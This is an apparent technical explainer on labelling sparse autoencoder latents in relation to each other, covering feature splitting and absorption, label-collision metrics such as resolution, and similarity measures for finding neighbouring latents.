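# Labelling sparse autoencoder latents in relation to each other: contrastive labels, parent-child descriptions and family summaries

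## Sparse dictionaries and how their latents get labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activity of another network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts people can interpret. Each of its units, called *latents*, is inactive on most text and activates on a particular kind, such as mentions of coffee. An SAE can have millions of latents, so a second language model usually writes a short label for each one from examples of text that activate it.

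That second model is given one latent at a time. Large SAEs contain many similar latents, and several may fire on coffee in slightly different circumstances and all be labelled "references to coffee". Relational labelling describes a latent in relation to others, by stating how it differs from a near-duplicate, which broader latent it falls under, or what a whole group of latents covers together.

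### What an SAE computes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers $\mathbf{x}$ for every token, called the activation vector. Researchers would like to read this vector as a combination of *features*, which are properties the model represents, such as "this text is in French". Single entries of the vector, called neurons, are a poor guide to features because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network can represent more features than its layer has dimensions if each feature has its own direction in activation space and the directions overlap a little.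 The overlap causes interference, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains. Reading the vector along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping feature present on the same input, which does little harm as long as few features are present at once.

An SAE looks for such directions. Its encoder turns the activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from that list. For latent $i$, the encoder computes

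$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is row $i$ of the encoder matrix, $b_i$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns negative values into zero. The decoder then adds up one vector per latent, plus an offset of its own:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$$

The SAE learns both matrices and all the offsets in training. The number $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of latent $i$ on this token, and the latent fires when its activation is above zero. The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$, column $i$ of the decoder matrix, is the latent's *decoder direction*, which the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. $F$ is the number of latents, or *dictionary width*.

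Training pushes in two directions at once. The loss that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used at the AI company Anthropic is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\Big]$$

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises every active latent in proportion to its contribution, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty, so that the SAE learns to use few latents. Some later designs fix the number of active latents instead. Anthropic's papers call the units "features". It is safer to keep the two words distinct, because one latent may capture a feature, several latents may share it, or no latent may capture it.

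If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, the dictionary has to be wider than the layer. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. For Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model, Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents (1M, 4M and 34M for short), and on average fewer than 300 latents fired per token. The largest dictionary in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* has 16 million latents and was trained on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. About 65% of the latents in the 34M dictionary never fired over a sample of ten million tokens, which still leaves nearly 12 million live latents to describe.

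### Labelling one latent at a time

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open pipeline for labelling latents. Its stages are explicit enough to serve as the model for producing an *isolated label*, a description written from one latent's own examples.

They first ran ten million tokens of web text through the language model and its SAE and recorded where each latent fired. This step loses some latents. For one SAE with 131,000 latents on Google's Gemma 2 9b, 15% never fired on the sample and 30% fired 200 times or fewer.

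Next, for each latent, they picked 40 excerpts of 32 tokens on which it fired, emphasised the firing tokens and listed their strengths. They showed these to an *explainer*, the language model Llama 3.1 70b, which wrote a short description of the latent. When the explainer saw only the strongest examples, it wrote concise labels that missed much of what the latent does at lower strength. Excerpts spread evenly over the whole range of strengths could lead to labels too broad to mean much.

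The last stage tests the label as a classifier, by checking whether another language model, the *judge*, can use the label alone to pick out the texts on which the latent fires. In *detection* scoring, the judge gets the label and a handful of texts and decides whether the latent fires anywhere in each one. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a latent labelled "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The judge should answer yes for a sentence about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski, and no for a line about month names in *The Lord of the Rings* and a scrap about advertising rules. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge decides whether the latent fires on the marked tokens. For the same latent, marks around "tight end" are right, but marks around "about" in a sentence on offensive line coaches are wrong, even though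 the sentence concerns football.

A judge can do well on detection without knowing which token activates the latent. A label that names the right tokens but ignores their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, particularly for common tokens. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score. Across 81 labels, they found a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. Their main comparisons of labelling methods used over 500 latents, each with 100 texts on which it fired, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 on which it didn't.

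Any such score concerns the text that goes with a latent, so it cannot show that the network uses the latent for anything. Shi and colleagues also cite a result in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

Paulo and colleagues estimated that it would cost $200 to write labels for a million latents, and $588 to run detection on 100,000 of them with a Llama 70b judge. At those rates, fully testing a label costs about thirty times as much as writing it, so a scheme could show the explainer several latents per label before labelling became the main expense.

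Every stage of this pipeline handles a single latent. The explainer isn't shown the other latents that fire on the same excerpts, and the test doesn't check whether the label would fit another latent just as well. Paulo and colleagues list the selection of texts on which the latent doesn't fire as one of the things that need refinement. Texts that closely resemble the firing ones, or *hard negatives*, are the obvious candidates.

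### Splitting and absorption

In *feature splitting*, one latent of a narrow dictionary reappears as several more specific latents in a wider one. The standard example comes from Anthropic's three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. According to *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026), the 1M dictionary has one San Francisco latent, the 4M dictionary has two, and the 34M dictionary has eleven. Splitting can also occur within one dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE for Google's small model Gemma-2-2B had one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with an uppercase "L". They did not consider this much of a problem, since both latents were easy to identify.

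To measure splitting, Chanin and colleagues trained a simple classifier for a known property on the activations of the best $k$ latents, and then on the best $k+1$. If the extra latent improves the classifier sharply, the property is probably split across all of them. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of a model's personas, cites measurements of this type that average about 1.5 to 3 latents per feature. The eleven San Francisco latents are instead a count of related latents, which will generally be larger than the number a classifier needs.

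*Feature absorption*, in which a general latent fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent fires on them instead, is harder to spot. Chanin and colleagues studied latent 6510 in one Gemma-2-2B dictionary, which looks like a detector for tokens starting with "S". It fires on most such tokens but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to the word "short" in its various spellings, fires there instead. The decoder direction of latent 1085 contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as that of latent 6510, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the model's activation. When the researchers removed this component from latent 1085, switching the latent off no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

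The loss above explains why this happens. Suppose $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{h}$ are orthogonal unit vectors for "starts with S" and for the word "short", and the SAE has to reconstruct $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{h}$. If each direction has its own latent, both fire at strength 1 and the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single latent with decoder direction $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{h}$ reconstructs the vector equally well, with a penalty of $\lambda\|\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{h}\| = \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$. The "starts with S" latent must then not fire on "short", or the reconstruction would contain $\mathbf{s}$ twice. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this mechanism in a toy setting with four artificial features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature appeared only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing when the specific one was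 present. They also found absorption in every SAE they tested on a real language model.

Absorption is a problem for labelling because the evidence for it lies in texts the explainer never sees. All 40 excerpts for latent 6510 would show tokens that start with "S", so an explainer would have no reason to add "except 'short'" to the label "words starting with S". *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar case from a model trained on children's stories. A latent for female words in a 300-latent dictionary fires on "she", "her" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". Its counterpart in a 1,000-latent dictionary no longer fires on "Lily", which now has its own latent.

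Splitting also makes labels less useful by filling a dictionary with latents that look alike. Ronge and colleagues examined five coffee latents in a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, whose labels included "mentions of coffee and related terms", "references to coffee and coffee-related experiences" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". For each latent, they chose ten words that ought to suit its label better than the other four labels. After rescaling, the intended latent had the highest total activation on only two of the five word lists. The test is small, and using words without context put at least one latent at a disadvantage, because it fires after "cup of", even in "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone. Its label, "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", also fails to describe this behaviour. Ronge and colleagues found a *label collision* across different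 layers too, where three latents had the same label, "references to coffee", although one of them responds to the token "coff" and therefore to "coffin".

### One group, described four ways

An invented example makes the alternatives concrete. Bussmann and colleagues illustrate splitting with punctuation, where a latent for punctuation marks in general gives way to latents for periods, commas and question marks. Suppose a narrow dictionary has one latent, N, that fires on all punctuation marks, and a wider dictionary for the same layer has these five:

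| Latent | Fires on | Isolated label |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Periods, commas, colons, semicolons and exclamation marks, but not question marks | "punctuation marks" |
| P1 | The period that ends a sentence | "periods" |
| P2 | The period in an abbreviation or a number, as in "Dr." or "3.5" | "periods" |
| P3 | Question marks | "question marks" |
| P4 | Commas | "commas" |

An explainer could reasonably write each of the *isolated labels* from 40 excerpts. Two of the labels do not distinguish their latents from each other, and the label for P0 is wrong about question marks.

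A *contrastive label* describes how a latent differs from named similar latents. For example, P1's label might be "Periods that end a sentence; unlike P2, does not activate on periods in abbreviations and numbers." To write it, the explainer needs excerpts from both latents, so someone must first identify P1 and P2 as latents to compare.

A *parent-child description* describes a general latent and a more specific one in relation to each other. P0 becomes "Punctuation marks in general, except question marks, which its child P3 has taken over", and P3 becomes "Question marks; a child of P0 that fires in its place". Chanin and colleagues define the relation between features by co-occurrence, with the parent present whenever the child is. The features here meet that definition, since every question mark is a punctuation mark, but the latents don't, because P0 doesn't fire where P3 does. A pipeline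 that looked for parents only among latents that fire together would make P1, P2 and P4 children of P0 but find no parent for P3.

A *family summary* describes a group of related latents in one dictionary as a unit: "Punctuation. One general latent (P0) and four specific ones, for sentence-ending periods, periods in abbreviations and numbers, question marks, and commas. Colons, semicolons and exclamation marks have no latent of their own." The last sentence is true only of the group as a whole, so an explainer labelling the five latents separately would have had no reason to write it.

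## Measuring how many latents share a label

In the punctuation example, latents P1 and P2 have the same label, "periods". One shared label is easy to spot among five latents, but in a dictionary with tens of thousands of labels, we need to measure how many latents share one. The result also helps in deciding how much effort to put into relational labels.

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, offers two definitions. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a set of $N$ latents and $E(f)$ the label of latent $f$. The *collision cluster* of $f$ contains every latent with exactly the same label, including $f$ itself:

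$$\mathcal{C}_E(f) = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : E(g) = E(f)\}$$

The *resolution* of a set of labels is the number of bits that a label gives, on average, about which latent it belongs to. Pick a latent $F$ at random and read its label $A$. Beforehand there are $N$ candidates, which amounts to $\log_2 N$ bits of uncertainty. Afterwards only the members of one cluster remain, so the resolution is

$$I(F;A) = \log_2 N - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\log_2|\mathcal{C}_E(f)|$$

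To illustrate the formula, we can add three invented latents, C1, C2 and C3, to the five for punctuation. They fire on coffee in different settings, and all three have the label "references to coffee".

| Label | Latents | Cluster size | $\log_2$ of cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|
| "punctuation marks" | P0 | 1 | 0 |
| "periods" | P1, P2 | 2 | 1 |
| "question marks" | P3 | 1 | 0 |
| "commas" | P4 | 1 | 0 |
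| "references to coffee" | C1, C2, C3 | 3 | 1.58 |

Eight latents give $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of uncertainty. The last column's average over latents is $(2\times 1 + 3\times 1.58)/8 \approx 0.84$ bits, so the resolution is 2.16 bits, or 72% of the maximum. Contrastive labels for P1 and P2 would raise the resolution by 0.25 bits.

Resolution depends only on which labels are identical, not on whether they are accurate. Numbering the latents from 1 to 8 would give the full 3 bits without describing any of them. Higher resolution is an improvement only if the new labels are at least as accurate as the old ones.

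### An audit of 722 human labels

McCann applied these definitions to 722 of the short, human-written labels that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) published for the latents they examined in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They were looking for circuits, meaning groups of latents that together produce a particular behaviour, in Google's Gemma 2 2B and in Pythia 70M, a much smaller research model.

The 722 latents have only 235 different labels, and 593 latents (82.1%) share a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covers 101 of them. The resolution is 6.65 bits out of a possible 9.50, so knowing a latent's label still leaves about seven candidates (the missing 2.85 bits give $2^{2.85} \approx 7.2$). Part of the loss comes from having too few labels, since 235 labels can provide at most $\log_2 235 \approx 7.88$ bits. The remaining 1.2 bits are lost because some labels are much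 more common than others.

McCann also gives a mean cluster size of 3.07, which is 722 latents divided by 235 labels. This is an average over labels, and 129 of those labels occur only once. An average over latents describes a typical latent better. It weights each cluster by its size, so it equals the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by 722. The fifteen largest clusters, which McCann lists, alone bring this average to 20.2. The other published totals limit the sizes of the smaller clusters, which puts the full average between 21 and 24.

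Much of that average comes from the label "plural nouns", which covers 101 latents. Without them, the average falls to somewhere between 8 and 11. The share of latents in a collision falls only from 82% to 79%, so it depends little on this one label.

### What the audit can support

Marks and colleagues chose the latents in the corpus for their part in particular behaviours, so the corpus is not a random sample. As a result, thirteen of the fifteen most common labels concern grammatical number, such as "plural subjects" and "promotes singular verbs", and the other two are "she" and "he". A researcher studying how a model matches verbs to their subjects will collect many latents for plural nouns, and may not need to distinguish them.

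A small sample, by contrast, can make shared labels look unique. If a label fits exactly two latents in a dictionary and a researcher examines a random 1% of the dictionary, a sampled latent from that pair has only about a 1% chance of appearing alongside its partner. An audit that can't cover a whole dictionary should therefore compare each sampled label with every label in the dictionary, not just those in the sample.

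Many of the collisions also cross layers or models. Of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 60 appear in at least two layers. Each latent belongs to the SAE of one site (one component of one layer), so adding the site to the label ("plural nouns, layer 12, MLP") would distinguish latents at different sites. McCann counts cross-layer collisions as genuine because the latents are distinct objects. But these collisions need an index more than a better description, and anyone browsing a single dictionary would never see them.

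An index would still leave many of these labels ambiguous. All ten "she" latents sit at one site, as do all nine "he" latents. McCann's table gives 18 sites for the 101 "plural nouns" latents, so at most 17 of them can be alone at their site, and at least 84 share both site and label with another latent. Across all fifteen labels in the table, the same reasoning shows that at least 239 latents, a third of the corpus, share a label with another latent in the same SAE. This minimum relies on the table's caption, which defines the numbers as counts of sites, whereas the text treats the 18 as layers. It also assumes that the same layer and component in the two models count as two sites. If they count as one, the minimum is 142, or a fifth.

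The totals also don't add up. McCann reports 470 latents from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, with one duplicate, which makes 746, not 722. The percentages are consistent with 722, and a gap of 24 latents could not change the overall result, but the paper does not explain it.

The annotators' optional notes suggest why different latents share a label. Annotators added notes such as "algebra contexts", "scientific contexts" and "multiple languages" to various latents labelled "plural nouns", and noted that others predict "are" or "were". Of the 70 latents with notes, 39 have hedging words like "mostly" or "except". The annotators recorded these differences but left them out of the labels, which average just under three words, so a pipeline that keeps only the labels loses this information.

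### Counting collisions in machine labels

McCann did not measure machine-written labels, but expects them to collide at least as often, because an explainer sees fewer examples than a human expert and is judged by a score that doesn't penalise collisions. That is plausible if collisions are counted by meaning, but doubtful if they are counted by exact wording. A person labelling hundreds of latents reuses the same phrases word for word. An explainer writes each label separately, often at greater length, so two of its labels can mean the same thing without matching.

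*Exact-string counting*, McCann's method, is objective and takes little compute. It sorts the latents into clusters that never overlap, as the resolution formula requires, but it misses paraphrases, even among the human labels. In McCann's table, 18 latents are labelled "promotes plural verbs", 14 "predicts plural verbs" and 9 "promotes plural verb forms". If these labels mean the same thing, the latents form a cluster of 41, the second largest in the corpus. Across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Ronge and colleagues found over 150 latents whose labels mention coffee, and most of these labels differ slightly in wording.

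Differences in wording may also come from the labeller rather than the latent. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which presents a method for describing decoder directions directly, compares its labels with those on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAEs and machine-written labels for them. Neuronpedia labels one latent "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new method labels it "forever". The latent activates most strongly on the word "forever", in varied contexts. The broader label would also fit latents for "eternal" or "permanent", so a dictionary labelled in that style would have more collisions of meaning. Because the collision rate depends on both the dictionary and the labeller, an audit should name both.

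An audit also needs a rule for missing labels. In *Follow the Features* (2026), a study of how to choose training data using SAEs, the researchers looked up their four most important latents on Neuronpedia. The latents came from Gemma Scope 2, a set of public SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Three of the four had no record of the texts that activate them, and one of those three also had no label. Treating "not available" as a label would group unlabelled latents into one large false cluster, so an audit should exclude them and report how many it excluded. It can still count labels that lack activation records, but nobody can check whether those labels are right.

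*Embedding-based counting* can detect paraphrases. An embedding model turns each label into a vector, and labels with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. A dictionary with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs of labels, few enough to compare using vector arithmetic.

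It is hard to decide how similar two labels must be to count as the same. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided setting an absolute threshold. They sampled 2,000 latents from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and computed two similarities for every pair, one between decoder directions and one between label embeddings. They then took the 10% of pairs with the least similar decoder directions and measured what fraction were also among the 10% with the most similar labels. A high fraction means that the labeller gives similar descriptions to largely unrelated latents.

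| Labels | Distant pairs with very similar labels | Average label similarity of distant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, default | 15.92% | 0.475 |
| Neuronpedia, written by Claude | 6.66% | 0.406 |
| SAEExplainer | 3.74% | 0.383 |

He and colleagues trained their own model, SAEExplainer, to write labels that lead to activating texts. The gap between the two Neuronpedia rows may be more informative, since the researchers had no stake in it. The default labels came from a small model, GPT-4o-mini, and the others from a stronger Claude model. In one of their examples, two distant latents have the default labels "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". SAEExplainer labels one with HTML and CSS elements, and the other with code for seeding and migrating databases.

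If the labels were shuffled at random among the latents, about 10% of distant pairs would have very similar labels. With the default labels, the share is higher. One possible reason is that distant latents sometimes concern the same subject but push the model in opposite directions. Similar labels would be reasonable in those cases.

"Very similar" means the top 10% of pairs for that labeller, so these percentages are not collision rates. A labeller that wrote nearly the same sentence for every latent would still have only 10% of its pairs in that group. The average similarity in the last column doesn't have this problem, but stock phrases such as "references to" could raise it. Most importantly, the test covers only latents that are far apart, so it finds labels that are too vague but leaves out near-duplicates such as P1 and P2. He et al. want nearby latents, such as a pair for "has" and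 "have", to keep similar labels.

An absolute similarity threshold would come closer to a count. The auditor could set it by labelling the same latent twice from different excerpts and measuring how similar the two labels usually are. Two latents would then collide if their labels were at least that similar. But label A can be close to B and B to C while A and C are far apart, so similarity doesn't produce clean clusters. The auditor would have to report the number of close labels for each latent, which would no longer be a resolution in McCann's sense. Embedding similarity may also count good contrastive labels as collisions. "Periods that end a sentence, not those in abbreviations" and "periods in abbreviations, not those that end a sentence" have almost the same words and probably very similar embeddings, but they describe P1 and P2 correctly and tell them apart.

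*Judge-based counting* uses a language model to compare labels, because it can detect a "not" that an embedding may blur. Judging every pair would take too many model calls, so an auditor would first use embeddings to pick, say, the ten closest labels for each latent. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) includes two prompts that make roughly this kind of comparison. One has a model sort latents into a given number of clusters, and the other has it pick the $k$ latents most closely related to a target from a catalogue of one-sentence descriptions. Neither is suitable for counting, because the number of clusters or matches is fixed in advance. The model has to return $k$ matches even for a latent whose label is unique. A prompt for counting must allow for no matches, for example by asking whether two labels would pick out the same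 texts.

### Different labels that do not discriminate

All three methods compare labels only with each other, but two labels can differ in meaning without helping anyone tell the latents apart. The five coffee latents in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B show how to test for this. Their labels are five distinct strings, so exact-string counting finds no collisions and gives them full resolution, $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits.

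Ronge and colleagues wrote word lists for these labels, including "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for the café label, and "Pinot Noir" and "Cold brew" for the drinks label. They rescaled each latent's activations by dividing them by that latent's maximum, so latents with naturally large activations would not dominate. If the labels distinguish the latents, each latent should have the highest total on its own list.

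| List written for the label | Total for the latent with that label | Highest total of any latent |
|---|---|---|
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | 0.48 | 3.38 |
| "mentions of coffee and related terms" | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| "references to coffee and coffee-related experiences" | 0.86 | 1.81 |
| "references to cafés and coffee culture" | 4.18 | 4.18 |
| "references to coffee and its cultural significance" | 1.09 | 4.16 |

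Random guessing would put the intended latent first on one of the five lists on average, and on two or more lists about 26% of the time. Two successes out of five are therefore little evidence that the labels distinguish between latents, though five latents are too few to show that they don't.

The café label does well, with a total of 4.18 against 2.50 for the runner-up. The worst case is the list for "cultural significance", where the general latent "mentions of coffee and related terms" has nearly four times the total of the intended one. A general latent is likely to respond to many of the words that suit its more specific neighbours, so a latent's low rank on its own list doesn't prove that its label is false. The lists may also be part of the problem, since words without context put the context-dependent drinks latent at a disadvantage. A fairer test would use texts that activate one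 latent but not its neighbour, as McCann's proposed discrimination score does.

Ronge and colleagues' checks on layer 27 show differences between latents that a label could have captured. The latent "words related to coffee" fires on "frappuccino" and "arabica" but on none of the other coffee terms they tried. Two more latents, labelled "sentences that discuss coffee experiences and related cultural practices" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance", both fire on "arabica", "robusta" and "roastery", but only one also fires on "espresso", "latte" and "cappuccino". Their labels don't reflect this difference. The phrase "includes the names of coffee drinks" would separate them, at least on these words.

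### When a shared label is harmless

Some latents share a label because they do the same thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls this feature duplication and suggests looking for it by computing the cosine similarity between decoder directions. If two latents have almost the same direction and fire on the same texts, one label for both is correct, and an explainer asked to contrast them might invent a difference.

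Similar decoder directions alone don't show that two latents should share a label, because the encoder determines when each latent fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines redundancy by near-identical decoder directions, so two latents can count as redundant even if they fire in different places. A shared label for such a pair fairly describes what the latents contribute, but it doesn't show which one will be active on a given text. That matters little to someone who wants a rough list of the subjects in a text, but a great deal to someone who wants to switch off one latent and predict what will change.

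Latents in different layers can also share a label harmlessly. McCann points out that a model may carry the same concept through several layers as part of one computation, in which case the shared label is accurate. But a shared label is not evidence that this is happening. For example, Ronge and colleagues found three latents labelled "references to coffee", in layers 6, 19 and 29, that fire differently on the same text about coffee, and amplifying them has different effects.

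A collision also matters more when the latents involved account for more of the activation. McCann's resolution gives every latent equal weight, although activation is very unevenly spread. Zhang and Wang found that in SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten that fire most often account for a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. They also found that the latents with the largest share of activation are harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest. An audit could report both the number of latents in a collision and their share of the total activation, since a dictionary with few collisions might still be hard to read if they involve its most active latents.

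## Finding a latent's nearest neighbours

Every relational label depends on which latents the explainer compares. If it compared P1 with the comma latent P4 instead of with P2, it would probably write "periods, not commas", which would not distinguish P1 from P2. Public tools choose neighbours for their users. On Neuronpedia, for example, the page for a Pythia-70M latent labelled 'instances of the word "contrast."' has a panel for the top features by cosine similarity. Other measures of similarity can give quite different lists.

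### Comparing directions

*Decoder cosine* is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)=\frac{\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|}$$

Comparing latents' directions requires the SAE's weights but no text. For 32,768 latents whose directions have 4,096 entries each, comparing all 537 million pairs takes about 2.2 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds.

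Latents with similar decoder directions can still fire in different places. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAE latents, reports that when an SAE keeps only the strongest few latents on each token, a latent can have the right decoder direction for a feature and almost never fire on it, because another latent usually activates more strongly and is kept instead.

Decoder cosine can also understate the similarity between latents when an SAE has an unusual design. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is about SAEs whose decoder directions have only a few non-zero entries. Such a direction can't have a high cosine with one spread evenly over all entries, even if both latents represent the same feature, so the researchers compared firing patterns instead.

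*Encoder cosine* applies the same formula to the rows $\mathbf{w}_i$ of the encoder matrix and takes the same amount of compute. These rows help determine which activation vectors trigger a latent, so encoder cosine is closer to comparing when latents fire. But it doesn't account for the encoder's offsets, and two latents with identical rows and different offsets can fire on very different amounts of text. It also doesn't account for which activation vectors occur in practice.

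For both cosines, a search for the highest values misses latents that point in opposite directions. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, and found that these often come in nearly opposite pairs. They scored each latent by

$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\;\cos(\mathbf{w}_i,\mathbf{w}_j)\cdot\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)$$

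The score is the product of two cosines, so a nearly opposite pair with two cosines of −0.95 scores 0.90, as high as a nearly identical pair. Most of the dense latents scored above 0.9, and the researchers saw no nearly identical pairs among them. For example, latents 7541 and 2009 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B seem to track casino facts and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another. Neither latent seems to have a fixed subject, so the most useful information a label could give is that each is the other's opposite. A search has to include large negative cosines to find such pairs.

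### Comparing where latents fire

*Jaccard overlap* is the number of tokens on which both latents fire, divided by the number on which at least one does. If $A_i$ is the set of tokens on which latent $i$ fires, then

$$J(i,j)=\frac{|A_i\cap A_j|}{|A_i\cup A_j|}$$

Suppose latent A fires on 1,000 tokens, latent B fires on 900, and they share 300. Their overlap is only $300/(1000+900-300)\approx 0.19$, but 300 shared tokens is far more than chance would produce if the counts come from ten million tokens. Two unrelated latents with the same counts would share about 0.09 tokens on average.

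Counting how often two latents fire on the same token takes little extra computation, because the labelling pipeline has already recorded where each latent fires. With 50 active latents, each token has 1,225 pairs to count, or about 12 billion over ten million tokens.

Jaccard overlap doesn't account for how strongly latents fire, and it is low when one latent fires on many more tokens than the other. If a latent fires on 100 tokens, all of them among the 10,000 of a more general latent, their overlap is only 0.01. Rare latents also tend to have low overlap with everything. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* counts a latent as new if its best overlap with any latent of an ordinary SAE is below 0.1. Equally sparse random firing patterns routinely score below 0.1 too, so the paper compares its counts with random baselines. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), a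 study of image models, treats an overlap above 0.5 between latents with the same parent as a sign of possible redundancy. In one SAE design, about 1,700 latents for the image model CLIP and 700 for the image model DINO exceeded that threshold.

*Uncentred activation similarity* takes strength into account. In the form that Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use, it is

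$$\rho(i,j)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}}$$

where the averages run over tokens. This is the cosine between the two latents' lists of activations. If A and B always fire at strength 1, their similarity is $300/\sqrt{1000\times 900}\approx 0.32$. If they fire at strength 3 on the shared tokens and 1 elsewhere, it rises to 0.81. With those strengths reversed it falls to 0.05, although the Jaccard overlap is 0.19 in all three cases.

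"Uncentred" means that the formula doesn't subtract each latent's average activation. This makes little difference for sparse latents, but two unrelated latents that each fire at constant strength on half of all tokens would have a similarity of 0.5.

When a latent splits, activation similarity tends to give parent-child pairs higher scores than Jaccard overlap does. Suvorikova and colleagues consider an ideal split, in which each child copies its parent's activation on part of the parent's tokens. A child with a fraction $q$ of the parent's energy (its total squared activation) has a similarity of $\sqrt{q}$ with the parent. A child with a quarter of the energy therefore scores 0.5, whereas its Jaccard overlap would be 0.25 if the parent fired at constant strength.

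The children of an ideal split never fire together, so their similarity is zero on both measures. The same is true of P1 and P2, because no period both ends a sentence and sits inside "3.5". A search based on firing would therefore not pair them.

Both measures also depend on the choice of text. Suvorikova and colleagues used optimal transport, which matches whole dictionaries at once, to measure the mismatch between SAEs from different training runs on a very small model, TinyStories-1M. The mismatch was 2.6% larger on stories about family than on stories about animals. This difference didn't hold consistently in larger models, but it is a reason to record the corpus along with the neighbours.

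### Comparing effects on the output

A third approach is to remove each latent's contribution and compare how the model's output changes. Let $G$ be the rest of the model, from this layer to the output. Removing latent $i$ changes the output by

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}_i(\mathbf{x})=G(\mathbf{x}-f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i)-G(\mathbf{x})$$

and the *causal similarity* of two latents is

$$c(i,j)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\boldsymbol{\delta}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\boldsymbol{\delta}_i\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|\boldsymbol{\delta}_j\|^2}}$$

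This measure needs by far the most compute. With 50 active latents per token, ten million tokens would require 500 million partial runs of the model, so in practice it suits a shortlist from a measure that needs less.

Suvorikova and colleagues show how it relates to the others. For small changes, $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ is roughly $-f_i\,\mathbf{J}\mathbf{d}_i$, where the matrix $\mathbf{J}$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the activation vector. If $\mathbf{J}$ is the same for every input, then

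$$c(i,j)\approx\rho(i,j)\cdot\cos(\mathbf{J}\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{J}\mathbf{d}_j)$$

The second factor can't exceed 1 in size, so causal similarity can't exceed activation similarity. Latents that never fire together have a causal similarity of zero, even if removing either one has the same kind of effect. For pairs like P1 and P2, the second factor alone is more useful, because it compares the effects without requiring the latents to fire together.

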